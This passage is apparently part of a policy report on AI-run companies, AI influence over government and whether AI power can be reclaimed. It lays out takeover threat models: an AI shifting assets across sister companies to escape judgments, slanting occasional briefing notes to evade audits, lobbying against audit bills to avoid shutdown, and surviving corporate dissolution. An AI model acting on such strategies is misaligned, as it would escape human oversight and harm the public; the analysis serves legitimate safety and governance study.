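Two governments have since proposed letting AI run companies openly. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would loosen the country's companies law and add new legal forms linked to AI, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval.

Argentina's draft corporate law still requires several people in the companies that newspapers described as having no humans. The most autonomous form is modelled on a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The Next Web (2026) reports that even this form needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a compliance officer wherever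 money-laundering rules apply. Milei has said that companies must disclose their ultimate owners, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. But none of these people has to direct the company, and the promoter's unlimited liability seems to cover only obligations from its formation.

Milei's legal argument draws on *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so few people would knowingly invest in one run by software. Critics quoted by PYMNTS say that the new companies, combined with Milei's plan to leave AI unregulated, would create "programmed impunity".

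*Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that people in such a country could end up "ruled by non-human corporations". The columnist replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, since they pursue profit whatever the harm to human life. The comparison has limits, because a corporation's human managers can refuse an order, leak it or go to prison for it.

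Milei answered Harari in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), an official statement from Argentina's Office of the President. He argues that if AI-run companies are riskier, their victims have even more need of a company whose assets they can claim. Harari says both that an AI may behave recklessly because nobody can imprison it and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for an AI. Milei sees a tension between these claims and concludes that AI-run firms will probably take fewer risks than human-run ones.

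A firm desperate to avoid bankruptcy may turn down a risky investment, but it also has a strong motive to break the law by hiding its losses or getting rid of an inspector.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware's plans matter well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The plan began with a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News, the state's press service. The resulting draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager.

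An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would operate inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a business gets exemptions from some rules. The programme would last 30 months, and each company's test could last up to 24. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's chief justice would approve applicants, usually within 30 days. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. The draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals, so the company could test its business only with other organisations, and a shop like Andon Market would not qualify.

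Each AIC would have one member, either a person or a Delaware entity such as an ordinary LLC. The member would have to keep the company solvent and above the minimum capital set by the Secretary of State. In return, the member would not have to pay for harm the AI did. The member would lose this protection if the company lacked enough capital, if the member used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if the member allowed business that they knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

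An AIC would have to include "AIC" or the phrase it stands for in its name. Before dealing with another organisation, it would have to tell that organisation who was behind the test, that a liability shield applied, and where to complain. The public would learn much less, because the records that companies gave the regulator would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

The Secretary of State could end a test by dissolving the AIC immediately if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the law, strayed from its purpose or harmed the state's residents. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

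The draft also blocks Bayern's route. An AIC with no member dissolves, the operating agreement cannot change that rule, and one AIC cannot own another. But an ordinary LLC can own an AIC, and the draft does not specify who must control the LLC. It also defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", which excludes the misaligned agent that a supervisor would most need to catch.

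Supporters of giving AI agents a legal form say the agents will do business anyway, so they should be identifiable under the law. In *Fortune* (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, head of the company Norm Ai, wrote that legal form makes an AI "legible to law" and gives people an entity to sue for damages. Nay had argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly stop an AI from running a company with no human in charge (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

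Both have an interest in the plan. One would run the programme and the other's firm is building it, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes. Corporate taxes and fees make up about a third of Delaware's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

The law professor Andrew Baker called the liability shield excessively generous. Jenkins (2026), a writer on corporate law, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also mentions that another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubts the shield would work. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, warns more generally that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts".

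On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the draft. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature. Jenkins expected it to be introduced in 2027.

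### Why state bans may miss the target

By contrast, at least four other American states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, prohibit AI personhood, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). The bans are probably popular. Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against AI personhood, cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. In the same poll, 11 per cent thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

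Laws that bar courts and agencies from treating an AI model as a person do not clearly stop a model from making every decision in a company, which is already a legal person. North Dakota's definition of a person, for example, excludes artificial intelligence but includes organisations. A company there with a human owner and an AI model that chooses its products, staff and political donations would still be an organisation, and therefore a person.

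*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article based on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, found that the representatives used genetics as the test of personhood, which may explain the gap. AI fails that test, but so do corporations, which are legal persons anyway.

Since January 2026, California has instead barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. This helps victims only if they can find a defendant who has the money to pay them.

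### A-corps: making AI agents answerable

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how hard it can be to find the right defendant. In 2030, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and some of these AIs use a defence contractor's network without permission. When FBI agents come to the man's door three months later, several of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network, or even how many there were.

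Arbel and colleagues want two kinds of identification. *Thin* identity connects each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity identifies an AI agent with stable goals, so that penalties reach the agent that caused the harm. They think human liability alone will leave gaps, since owners cannot watch everything their agents do.

The proposed *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that humans own and AI runs. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. It acts only through a secure digital certificate, so a contract without the certificate does not bind it. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. This solves thin identity because every valid action can be traced to a named owner.

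Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Any AI needs resources for its goals, above all computing power, and would hold them through its A-corp. A manager that gave control to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would check its subordinates carefully. Some managers would make mistakes, but their A-corps would waste money, lose to competitors and run out of computing power. The surviving A-corps would each behave like one agent with coherent goals. Each would obey the law even if it did not care about it, because damages would leave it less to spend on its goals.

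*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) partly tests the idea that markets weed out bad management. In its economic model, AI agents can divert computing power from their work to an unauthorised task. As they divert more, the computing power left for useful work becomes more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits everyone, and that risk reduces the return to honest work more than the return to diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. With plausible numbers, it settles only at a fairly low level, but Pinter got those numbers by asking AI models, so they are weak evidence.

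### M-corps: companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a December 2026 paper, which Markovic describes. They think an AI-run company, which they call a machine corporation or *M-corp*, would gain a company's rights while escaping much of the accountability.

In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) to incorporate, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files many court challenges at once and moves that company's assets to existing and newly founded sister companies. ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, notes that most existing DAOs run on very passive software, so the legal form is more developed than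 the companies Hoel and Aguirre describe.

A human manager who breaks a rule risks prison as well as a fine. Hoel and Aguirre point out that an M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break the rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. Proving a crime would also be hard. Corporate guilt usually depends on what employees intended, and an M-corp's intentions would have to be found in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents, possibly in a form people cannot read.

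Delaware's draft would weaken parts of this scenario. It presumes that an AI manager knows every fact it possesses or can work out, and that it intends the foreseeable results of its acts, so a claimant would not have to search its logs for evidence of intent. The draft's main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. But the text allows only the human or corporate member to sue to enforce an AIC's rights, so a flood of court challenges would need the member's cooperation. However, an AI planning such a flood would avoid Delaware's sandbox and use an ordinary company.

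People were splitting businesses into separate companies to limit liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the owner of a taxi business had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A man injured by one of the cabs tried to hold the owner personally liable, but the state's highest court ruled that his complaint as written did not justify it. Software would make dividing a business this way faster and cheaper.

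### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts assume that the AI weighs likely gains against likely losses. An M-corp that breaks the law when the profit exceeds the fine is responding to liability as Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to. The accounts disagree about what the AI itself loses when its company takes a loss.

Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company a gain *g*. The chance of a successful lawsuit is *q*, the fine is *F*, the company has assets *A*, and its manager can move an amount *M* out of reach before the judgment. Breaking the rule pays if

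*g* > *q* × min(*F*, *A* − *M*)

The right-hand side uses the smaller of the fine and the remaining assets, because a court cannot collect more than what remains. As an example, suppose the gain is $200,000, the fine is $2 million, the chance of losing in court is 25 per cent and the remaining assets are $1 million.

| What the manager does with the assets | Most the court can collect | Expected penalty | Does breaking the rule pay? |
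|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them in the company | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Moves 90 per cent to a sister company | $100,000 | $25,000 | Yes |

Arbel and colleagues in effect describe the top row, where the AI's resources stay in one company and a judgment against that company causes a real loss. Hoel and Aguirre describe the bottom row. To deter the company in that row, a court would need to be able to collect at least $800,000, and raising the fine to $20 million would make no difference.

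They disagree, then, about whether one set of goals stays tied to one company. Arbel and colleagues give a good reason why an AI would keep control away from AIs with different goals, but that reason doesn't apply to copies that have the same goals and run a hundred other companies. An AI with such copies could let one company go bankrupt, much as a retailer closes a branch, because the others would still pursue its goals. Milei uses Harari's comparison of bankruptcy with death to argue that AI-run firms will be cautious, but the comparison fails for the same reason.

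The law could push companies towards the top row. Courts can already reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, although a transfer abroad may be hard to trace. Capital requirements make copies expensive. If Delaware set its minimum at $100,000, a thousand sister AICs would together have to keep $100 million in cash and similar assets, and pay another $1 million a year in tax. Arbel and colleagues would also require a human owner for every A-corp, so each copy would need a person's name on the register. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to stop people from renting out their names.

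These rules work only if an AI cannot choose a company that is exempt from them. An AI with nothing to hide might want the A-corp's secure certificate, but one planning fraud would prefer a company without these rules, such as one registered in the Marshall Islands. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that penalties would deter an AI. Its AI agents lived in a simulated society that punished crimes, and the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one game hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on, because its instructions told it to create conflict and it treated being reported as more conflict. The researchers wrote that role, so the result is little evidence of how often real agents would ignore penalties.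 But it fits Arbel and colleagues' own condition that a penalty deters an AI only if it gets in the way of the AI's goal. Damages would deter an AI that wanted money for something ten years away, but might not deter one that needed its company only to defeat a single bill this year.

Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that an AI with assets might behave more cautiously because it could fear losing them and want to build up more. But the desire to build up more also creates a takeover risk, since an A-corp that never broke a law could still grow rich enough to influence lawmakers.

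### Rights as a safety measure

Before the A-corp proposal, Salib and Goldstein argued that people would be safer if AI had the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already do. Their argument is based on game theory and does not depend on AI being conscious.

In this hypothetical, a capable AI and a human society have different goals. Each can either leave the other alone or try to destroy or permanently disempower it. The scores below are invented, with the human society's score first.

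| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and score 1, although both would prefer 3. Simply promising peace does not help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

Trade could change the scores. If an AI can own what it earns and enforce its contracts, the two sides can make small deals year after year, and an attack would end them. Let *v* be the yearly value of trade to the AI, and let δ be the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. If *W* is what it expects to get from attacking, after allowing for the risk of failure, then peace is better for the AI when

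*v* / (1 − δ) > *W*

If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and trade is worth 10 a year, peace is worth 200 to the AI, so it would not attack for an expected gain of 150. People can make the same calculation, so neither side needs to rely on the other's kindness.

As AI improves, it may learn to do for itself most of what it used to buy from people, and *v* might fall to 5. Peace would then be worth 100, less than the attack. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but the AI's gains from it could be smaller than what it would get by taking people's land and power stations.

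Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AIs rights is also about preventing violent conflict. An AI taking power through institutions would not need to attack anyone, and the rights it would use most are those to own property and make contracts. It could keep every agreement, gain a little from each, and end up owning the companies everyone else depends on. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would make war less attractive to such an AI, but they would also make the peaceful route easier.

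*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that the off-switch problem is "already solved" for AI-run companies, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. Delaware's draft, for example, would let the Secretary of State order an AIC's dissolution at once.

But dissolving a company does not switch off the AI that ran it. Liquidators can sell the assets and close the accounts while the model keeps running on rented servers or manages a sister company in another country. Delaware separately requires applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent, but owners of ordinary companies make no such promise.

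The power to dissolve companies is also in tension with Salib and Goldstein's argument. An AI has reason to stay peaceful only if it expects to keep its property. If officials can take that property with little warning, the AI has less to lose by attacking and more reason to attack first. Requiring strict legal grounds and a court hearing before dissolution would make the property more secure, but would also give a misaligned AI more time to move its assets.

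## Influence over government decisions

The agent in the opening example used its company to pay for a campaign against the audit bill. Campaigning, lobbying, donating and commenting on proposed rules are all ways to influence a government from outside, together called the *outside channel*. They all require money and a human proxy or a company to spend it.

In the *inside channel*, officials use the AI to summarise evidence and draft advice, so the AI shapes what they know before they decide. It doesn't need lobbyists or money of its own, because the government pays for the service.

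Lobbying and political donations are easier to watch than advice given inside government, where a briefing note may have only one reader. American lobbyists have to register their clients, journalists can look up many donors, and opponents can hire lobbyists of their own.

### What money buys

Donations are a poor way to buy votes in a legislature. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the US Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three quarters of the results, donations had no detectable effect on how members voted, or seemed to work against the donor.

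Money is better at getting access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations.

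Lobbying can pay off even when it rarely changes the result. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied energy policy in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but the average return was over 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much to the firms.

Suppose $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of defeating an audit bill from 50 to 51 per cent. A firm that would lose $200 million under the bill saves $2 million on average, twice what it spent. A misaligned AI that expects an audit to end in its shutdown might value that one percentage point much more highly, and pay for lobbying that would not be worth the cost to a firm.

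The AI would also have an easier task if it only wanted to prevent a law. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that most attempts to change existing policy failed. The better-funded side had little advantage. But supporters of a bill can try again the next year, so the AI would have to keep winning.

Submitting comments on proposed rules costs much less than lobbying. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. The regulator had proposed the repeal before the comments came in, so they probably didn't change the outcome.

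Language models can make fake constituent messages harder to spot. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students' emails. A reply is little influence in itself, but it shows that the legislators' offices mostly took the emails for constituents' letters.

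### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because so little was spent in 2024, at most about $62,000. The research firm AdImpact had forecast $10.8 billion of political advertising for the 2026 elections. If that forecast was about right, AI-generated ads made up less than 2 per cent of the spending.

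Some of these ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI.

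People chose the messages in these ads and paid to place them, so the figures show what means of influence are available but are not evidence that any AI wanted a particular result.

A misaligned AI could use the same methods, and its videos would not stand out among the many others that are synthetic and unlabelled. It would still have to buy airtime, and it would need a group to put its name to the ads because American law requires most federal campaign ads to disclose who paid for them. The spending figures do not show whether AI-generated ads win more votes than ordinary ones.

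### Shaping what officials read

An AI inside a ministry can mislead an official without writing anything false. Suppose the official asks for a one-page note on whether audits make AI systems safer. Six good studies favour audits and four do not, and the page has room for five. The AI includes all four sceptical studies and one favourable one. Every sentence in the note is accurate, but the official wrongly concludes that most of the good studies are sceptical of audits.

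An auditor who had all ten studies could notice this. Only 6 of the 252 ways to choose five studies out of ten include all four sceptical ones, so a random choice would do so about once in 42 times. A milder slant is harder to see. At least three sceptical studies would be included by chance about 26 per cent of the time, so one such note is not proof of a slant. Four such notes in a row would happen by chance less than once in 200 times.

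An AI that slanted every briefing note would be fairly easy to catch if somebody kept the studies it left out and checked the notes against them, but one that slanted only one note in fifty, on the decisions it cared about most, would be much harder to catch. Whether a slanted note would change a decision depends on how the government makes it. A minister may approve a minor regulation on the strength of one memo, but a major bill passes through committees, several departments and a hostile opposition, each with its own sources.

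### Anthropic's government pathway

Anthropic has analysed the risk of its own models influencing government decisions from the inside. It listed this risk in a pilot risk report in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and its February 2026 report includes it among eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The February report calls it *decision sabotage within major governments*. In this pathway, a model with a large influence on the information and ideas reaching decision-makers would use that influence to steer important government actions towards its own interests, for example by getting itself more access.

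Anthropic believes that use within AI companies carries the most risk. Models get their most powerful access there first, computing power is within reach, and sabotage could affect how the company trains later models. Anthropic attributes "a large majority" of the remaining risk to governments. It gives no figures, so this ranking is a judgement. The ranking is plausible, because few organisations other than governments can make rules that bind everyone else, including the companies that build AI.

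The report rates each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest single action would be. It rates decision sabotage as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. The model would have to choose what to show decision-makers and their advisers across many interactions, subtly enough that no one became concerned. No single choice would be as hard as stealing its own weights, which the report rates as highly complex.

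Anthropic names three mitigating factors for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

| Mitigating factor | Stated strength | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent disposition to do this | Strong | The pathway takes frequent misbehaviour in many contexts, and tests found no goals that would produce it |
| Governments restrict what models can do | Moderate | Governments, and legislatures especially, are slow to adopt new technology, and AI does not have a reputation for being highly reliable |
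| Monitoring | Weak | Anthropic sees much less of what happens at customers, though officials might notice odd reasoning or inexplicable recommendations |

Anthropic's argument relies mostly on the model's disposition, which it finds "largely sufficient to rule out risk". The argument is better at ruling out an AI that slants every note than one that slants a few. The direct evidence about government work is also thin, since it comes from "a few very lightweight assessments" within a broader automated audit.

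Anthropic accepts that it can't fully rule out a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an adversary has planted in the model and that appears only under certain conditions. It has seen no successful example, but it can't test its models in realistic conditions because it knows too little about how governments use them.

Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a variant for classified government work that refuses fewer requests. In tests, the variant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more willing to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. Its scores for deception and sabotage barely changed. These results are mildly reassuring about the risk of a model influencing government from within, but they concern misuse by officials more than whether the model would mislead them.

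METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an almost identical stand-alone version of the sabotage analysis and had access to an unredacted copy. METR (2026) lists decision sabotage as the last of the eight pathways, but this restates Anthropic's threat model and is not independent support for the strength ratings. In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which does not cover the government pathway.

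### What changed by August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists only six pathways. It omits the government pathway and others that depend on outside customers, because few such customers had access to the model. The August report restored the government pathway under the name *undermining decisions within major governments*.

Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covers all eight pathways together, and hacking incidents are weak evidence about whether a model would slant a briefing. The August report still treats outside use as less risky than Anthropic's own, on the grounds that there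 is less of it and customers are more cautious.

The February definition of the threat included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the April and August reports exclude honest mistakes. An AI that accidentally misinforms a minister therefore no longer meets the definition, although the minister may make the same bad decision as if the AI had done so deliberately.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees that the risk is at least "low" and would lean towards "medium". One of his objections is to how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. The monitoring skips any step in which the model doesn't use a software tool, on the assumption that such a step can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz points out that nobody would then check whether the model was trying to persuade its user. A government that copied this method would miss a slanted briefing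 note if the model wrote it without using a tool.

He also doubts that Anthropic would notice frequent misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This counts against the "strong" rating for the model's disposition, which depends on Anthropic noticing such things.

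The August report had also received less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review but had not done so by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

### How far governments already use AI

The "moderate" rating for restricted use assumes that governments adopt AI slowly. Much of the evidence against this was already public in February 2026.

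The US Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. In December the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million people.

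Legislatures have also moved quickly to adopt AI. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, but eighteen months later it announced a plan to provide Copilot to thousands of them.

Much government use of AI is routine drafting and summarising. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The government has also built Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to proposed policies into themes. With a tool like this, one AI could write thousands of responses and another could select which themes officials see.

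Some uses of AI are closer to the decision itself. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini draft regulations, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be good enough. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

In 2025 an engineer working on a cost-cutting programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had a language model read the department's contracts and flag those it could cancel. ProPublica found that the software read only the start of each contract and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, and officials said that people had reviewed each decision. Nothing suggests that the model had an aim of its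 own, but it helped choose which contracts the department looked at even though it was unreliable.

Anthropic's premise is that governments are slow to adopt AI and don't let it shape their most important decisions. The evidence contradicts the first claim, at least in the United States, but the second has held up better. Millions of people with access to a chatbot may use it mainly for emails, and a count of uses doesn't show which decisions they affected. A ministry could also adopt AI quickly and still rely on it less than Anthropic does.

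Anthropic listed what would undermine its assessment, including credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on a language model, whether Claude or another, in a way that could heavily influence high-stakes decisions. This condition is sensible, but it would be difficult to tell when a government had met it. Governments rarely publish how much of a minister's briefing an AI wrote, and classified work is even harder to examine. Language models' reputation for being unreliable will also protect governments less as the models improve.

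### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea is in economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Firms can influence regulation partly because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread out. A rule that costs 50 million people $2 each may bring one firm $100 million. Hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $2, but the firm can afford many lawyers. Regulators also depend on the industry for technical information, and some officials hope to work there later.

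An AI using the outside channel could capture a regulator in much the same way, by paying for experts and offering jobs through its companies. Capture through the inside channel would not require rewards. Officials could be honest, well paid and hostile to the industry, and still decide the way the AI wanted because they trusted its summaries.

Investigators who suspect capture usually ask who benefits. If an AI weakened an audit bill to avoid being switched off, its developer would also benefit by avoiding the cost of audits. Investigators would then suspect the developer's lobbyists, who might know nothing about it. If the AI had a stranger goal, there might be no obvious beneficiary.

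An industry also has to win over each agency separately, and its firms often want different things. One AI model could advise several agencies at once, as well as the legislative staff who are supposed to oversee them. It might also help an audit office assess the model's own developer. The office could give the same file to another company's model and compare the two summaries, which would expose a slant that only one of them had.

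## Can power held through institutions be taken back?

Officials who discover that an AI has been slanting their briefing notes can stop reading them. A bank can freeze a company's account, and staff can ignore a manager. The most serious objection to a takeover without weapons generalises from cases like these:

1. Power held through institutions exists only while people recognise it.
2. People can withdraw their recognition.
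3. An AI with no force of its own therefore never holds more than a loan, which people can call in.

If this is right, an AI could become rich and influential but could never disempower people, because they would always be able to change course.

### Power that rests on recognition

The philosopher John Searle's *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power* gives a modern version of the first premise. Some facts exist only because people accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as ten dollars, and the winner of an election counts as the president. The rights and duties that come with such a status "only exist as long as they are acknowledged". For example, Searle attributes the fall of communism and of apartheid in South Africa mainly to large numbers of people withdrawing their acceptance.

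David Hume applied the idea even to military rule in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he depended on the opinion of his guards. Two centuries earlier, Étienne de La Boétie had written in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." He reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and relies on his subjects for the rest.

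Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, objects that collective acceptance describes democracies and cannot explain how dictatorships last. Hume's partial answer was that a ruler can hurt few people with his own hands, so his subjects fear him because each presumes that the others will obey. A regime can survive on that presumption even if hardly anyone likes the regime.

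An AI's power seems to depend on recognition even more than an emperor's, since an AI has no hands. Its money is an entry in a bank's records, and its authority over staff comes from a contract. But its ability to do the work does not depend on recognition. Searle contrasts a president's power with that of a car engine, which is a physical fact whatever people think of it. An AI's skill at running a port is more like the engine's power. Parliament can decide that the AI is no longer the port's manager, but that decision won't give anyone else the skill to run the port.

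### What it takes to withdraw recognition

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, agreed with La Boétie that rulers depend on their subjects. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people, skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. All six require cooperation. But to cut them off, many people must refuse to cooperate and keep refusing despite punishment. They also need organisations of their own, such as unions or churches, because a ruler can deal with unorganised people one at a time.

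How hard it would be to take back an AI's power depends on what the AI does. If it trades through one company and keeps all its money in one bank, taking its power back would be easy. An official who suspected fraud could order the bank to freeze the account, and the bank could do so that afternoon. Nobody else would have to agree, and hardly anybody would notice.

Now imagine an AI that runs payroll, logistics and legal work for half an economy. The government has every right to cancel its contracts, but then wages would go unpaid and lorries would sit in their depots. Suppose that the half of the economy using the AI at first loses 60 per cent of its output and recovers steadily over 200 days. The total loss is

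0.5 × 0.6 × 200 / 2 = 30 days

of the whole economy's output, or about 8 per cent of a year's. That is a severe recession, but Britain lost more in 2020.

A country might sensibly accept this loss. If people valued control of their society at ten years' output, they should be willing to cancel the contracts even if that had only a 1 per cent chance of preventing a takeover.

Taking power back is difficult because each firm that drops the AI bears the loss alone, while everyone shares the extra safety. A haulage company that drops it immediately loses most of its output, and its competitors take its customers, but the AI is barely weaker.

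### When everyone waits for everyone else

Leaving gets cheaper as more firms leave, because replacement suppliers grow and more people learn to do the work, so each firm has a reason to let others go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will.

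Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, even though the crowd is almost identical.

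Suppose the 100 people are firms, and that leaving the AI takes the place of rioting. If the AI knew their thresholds, it could stop the whole exodus by offering one firm a discount.

Real thresholds would probably cluster around an average. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of firms whose threshold is no higher than *r*, and let *r*ₜ be the share that have left by round *t*. Then

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*r*ₜ)

and the departures stop when the share no longer changes. The table applies this equation to invented thresholds that follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely they spread around the average.

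| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of firms | 13 points | Nearly all |
| 25% of firms | 12 points | About 4% |
| 30% of firms | 13 points | About 1% |

Growing dependence could easily move an economy from the first row to the last. For example, firms might lay off the people who used to do the payroll and become a little more reluctant to stop using the AI. Their managers might distrust the AI as much as before, but almost none would act on that distrust.

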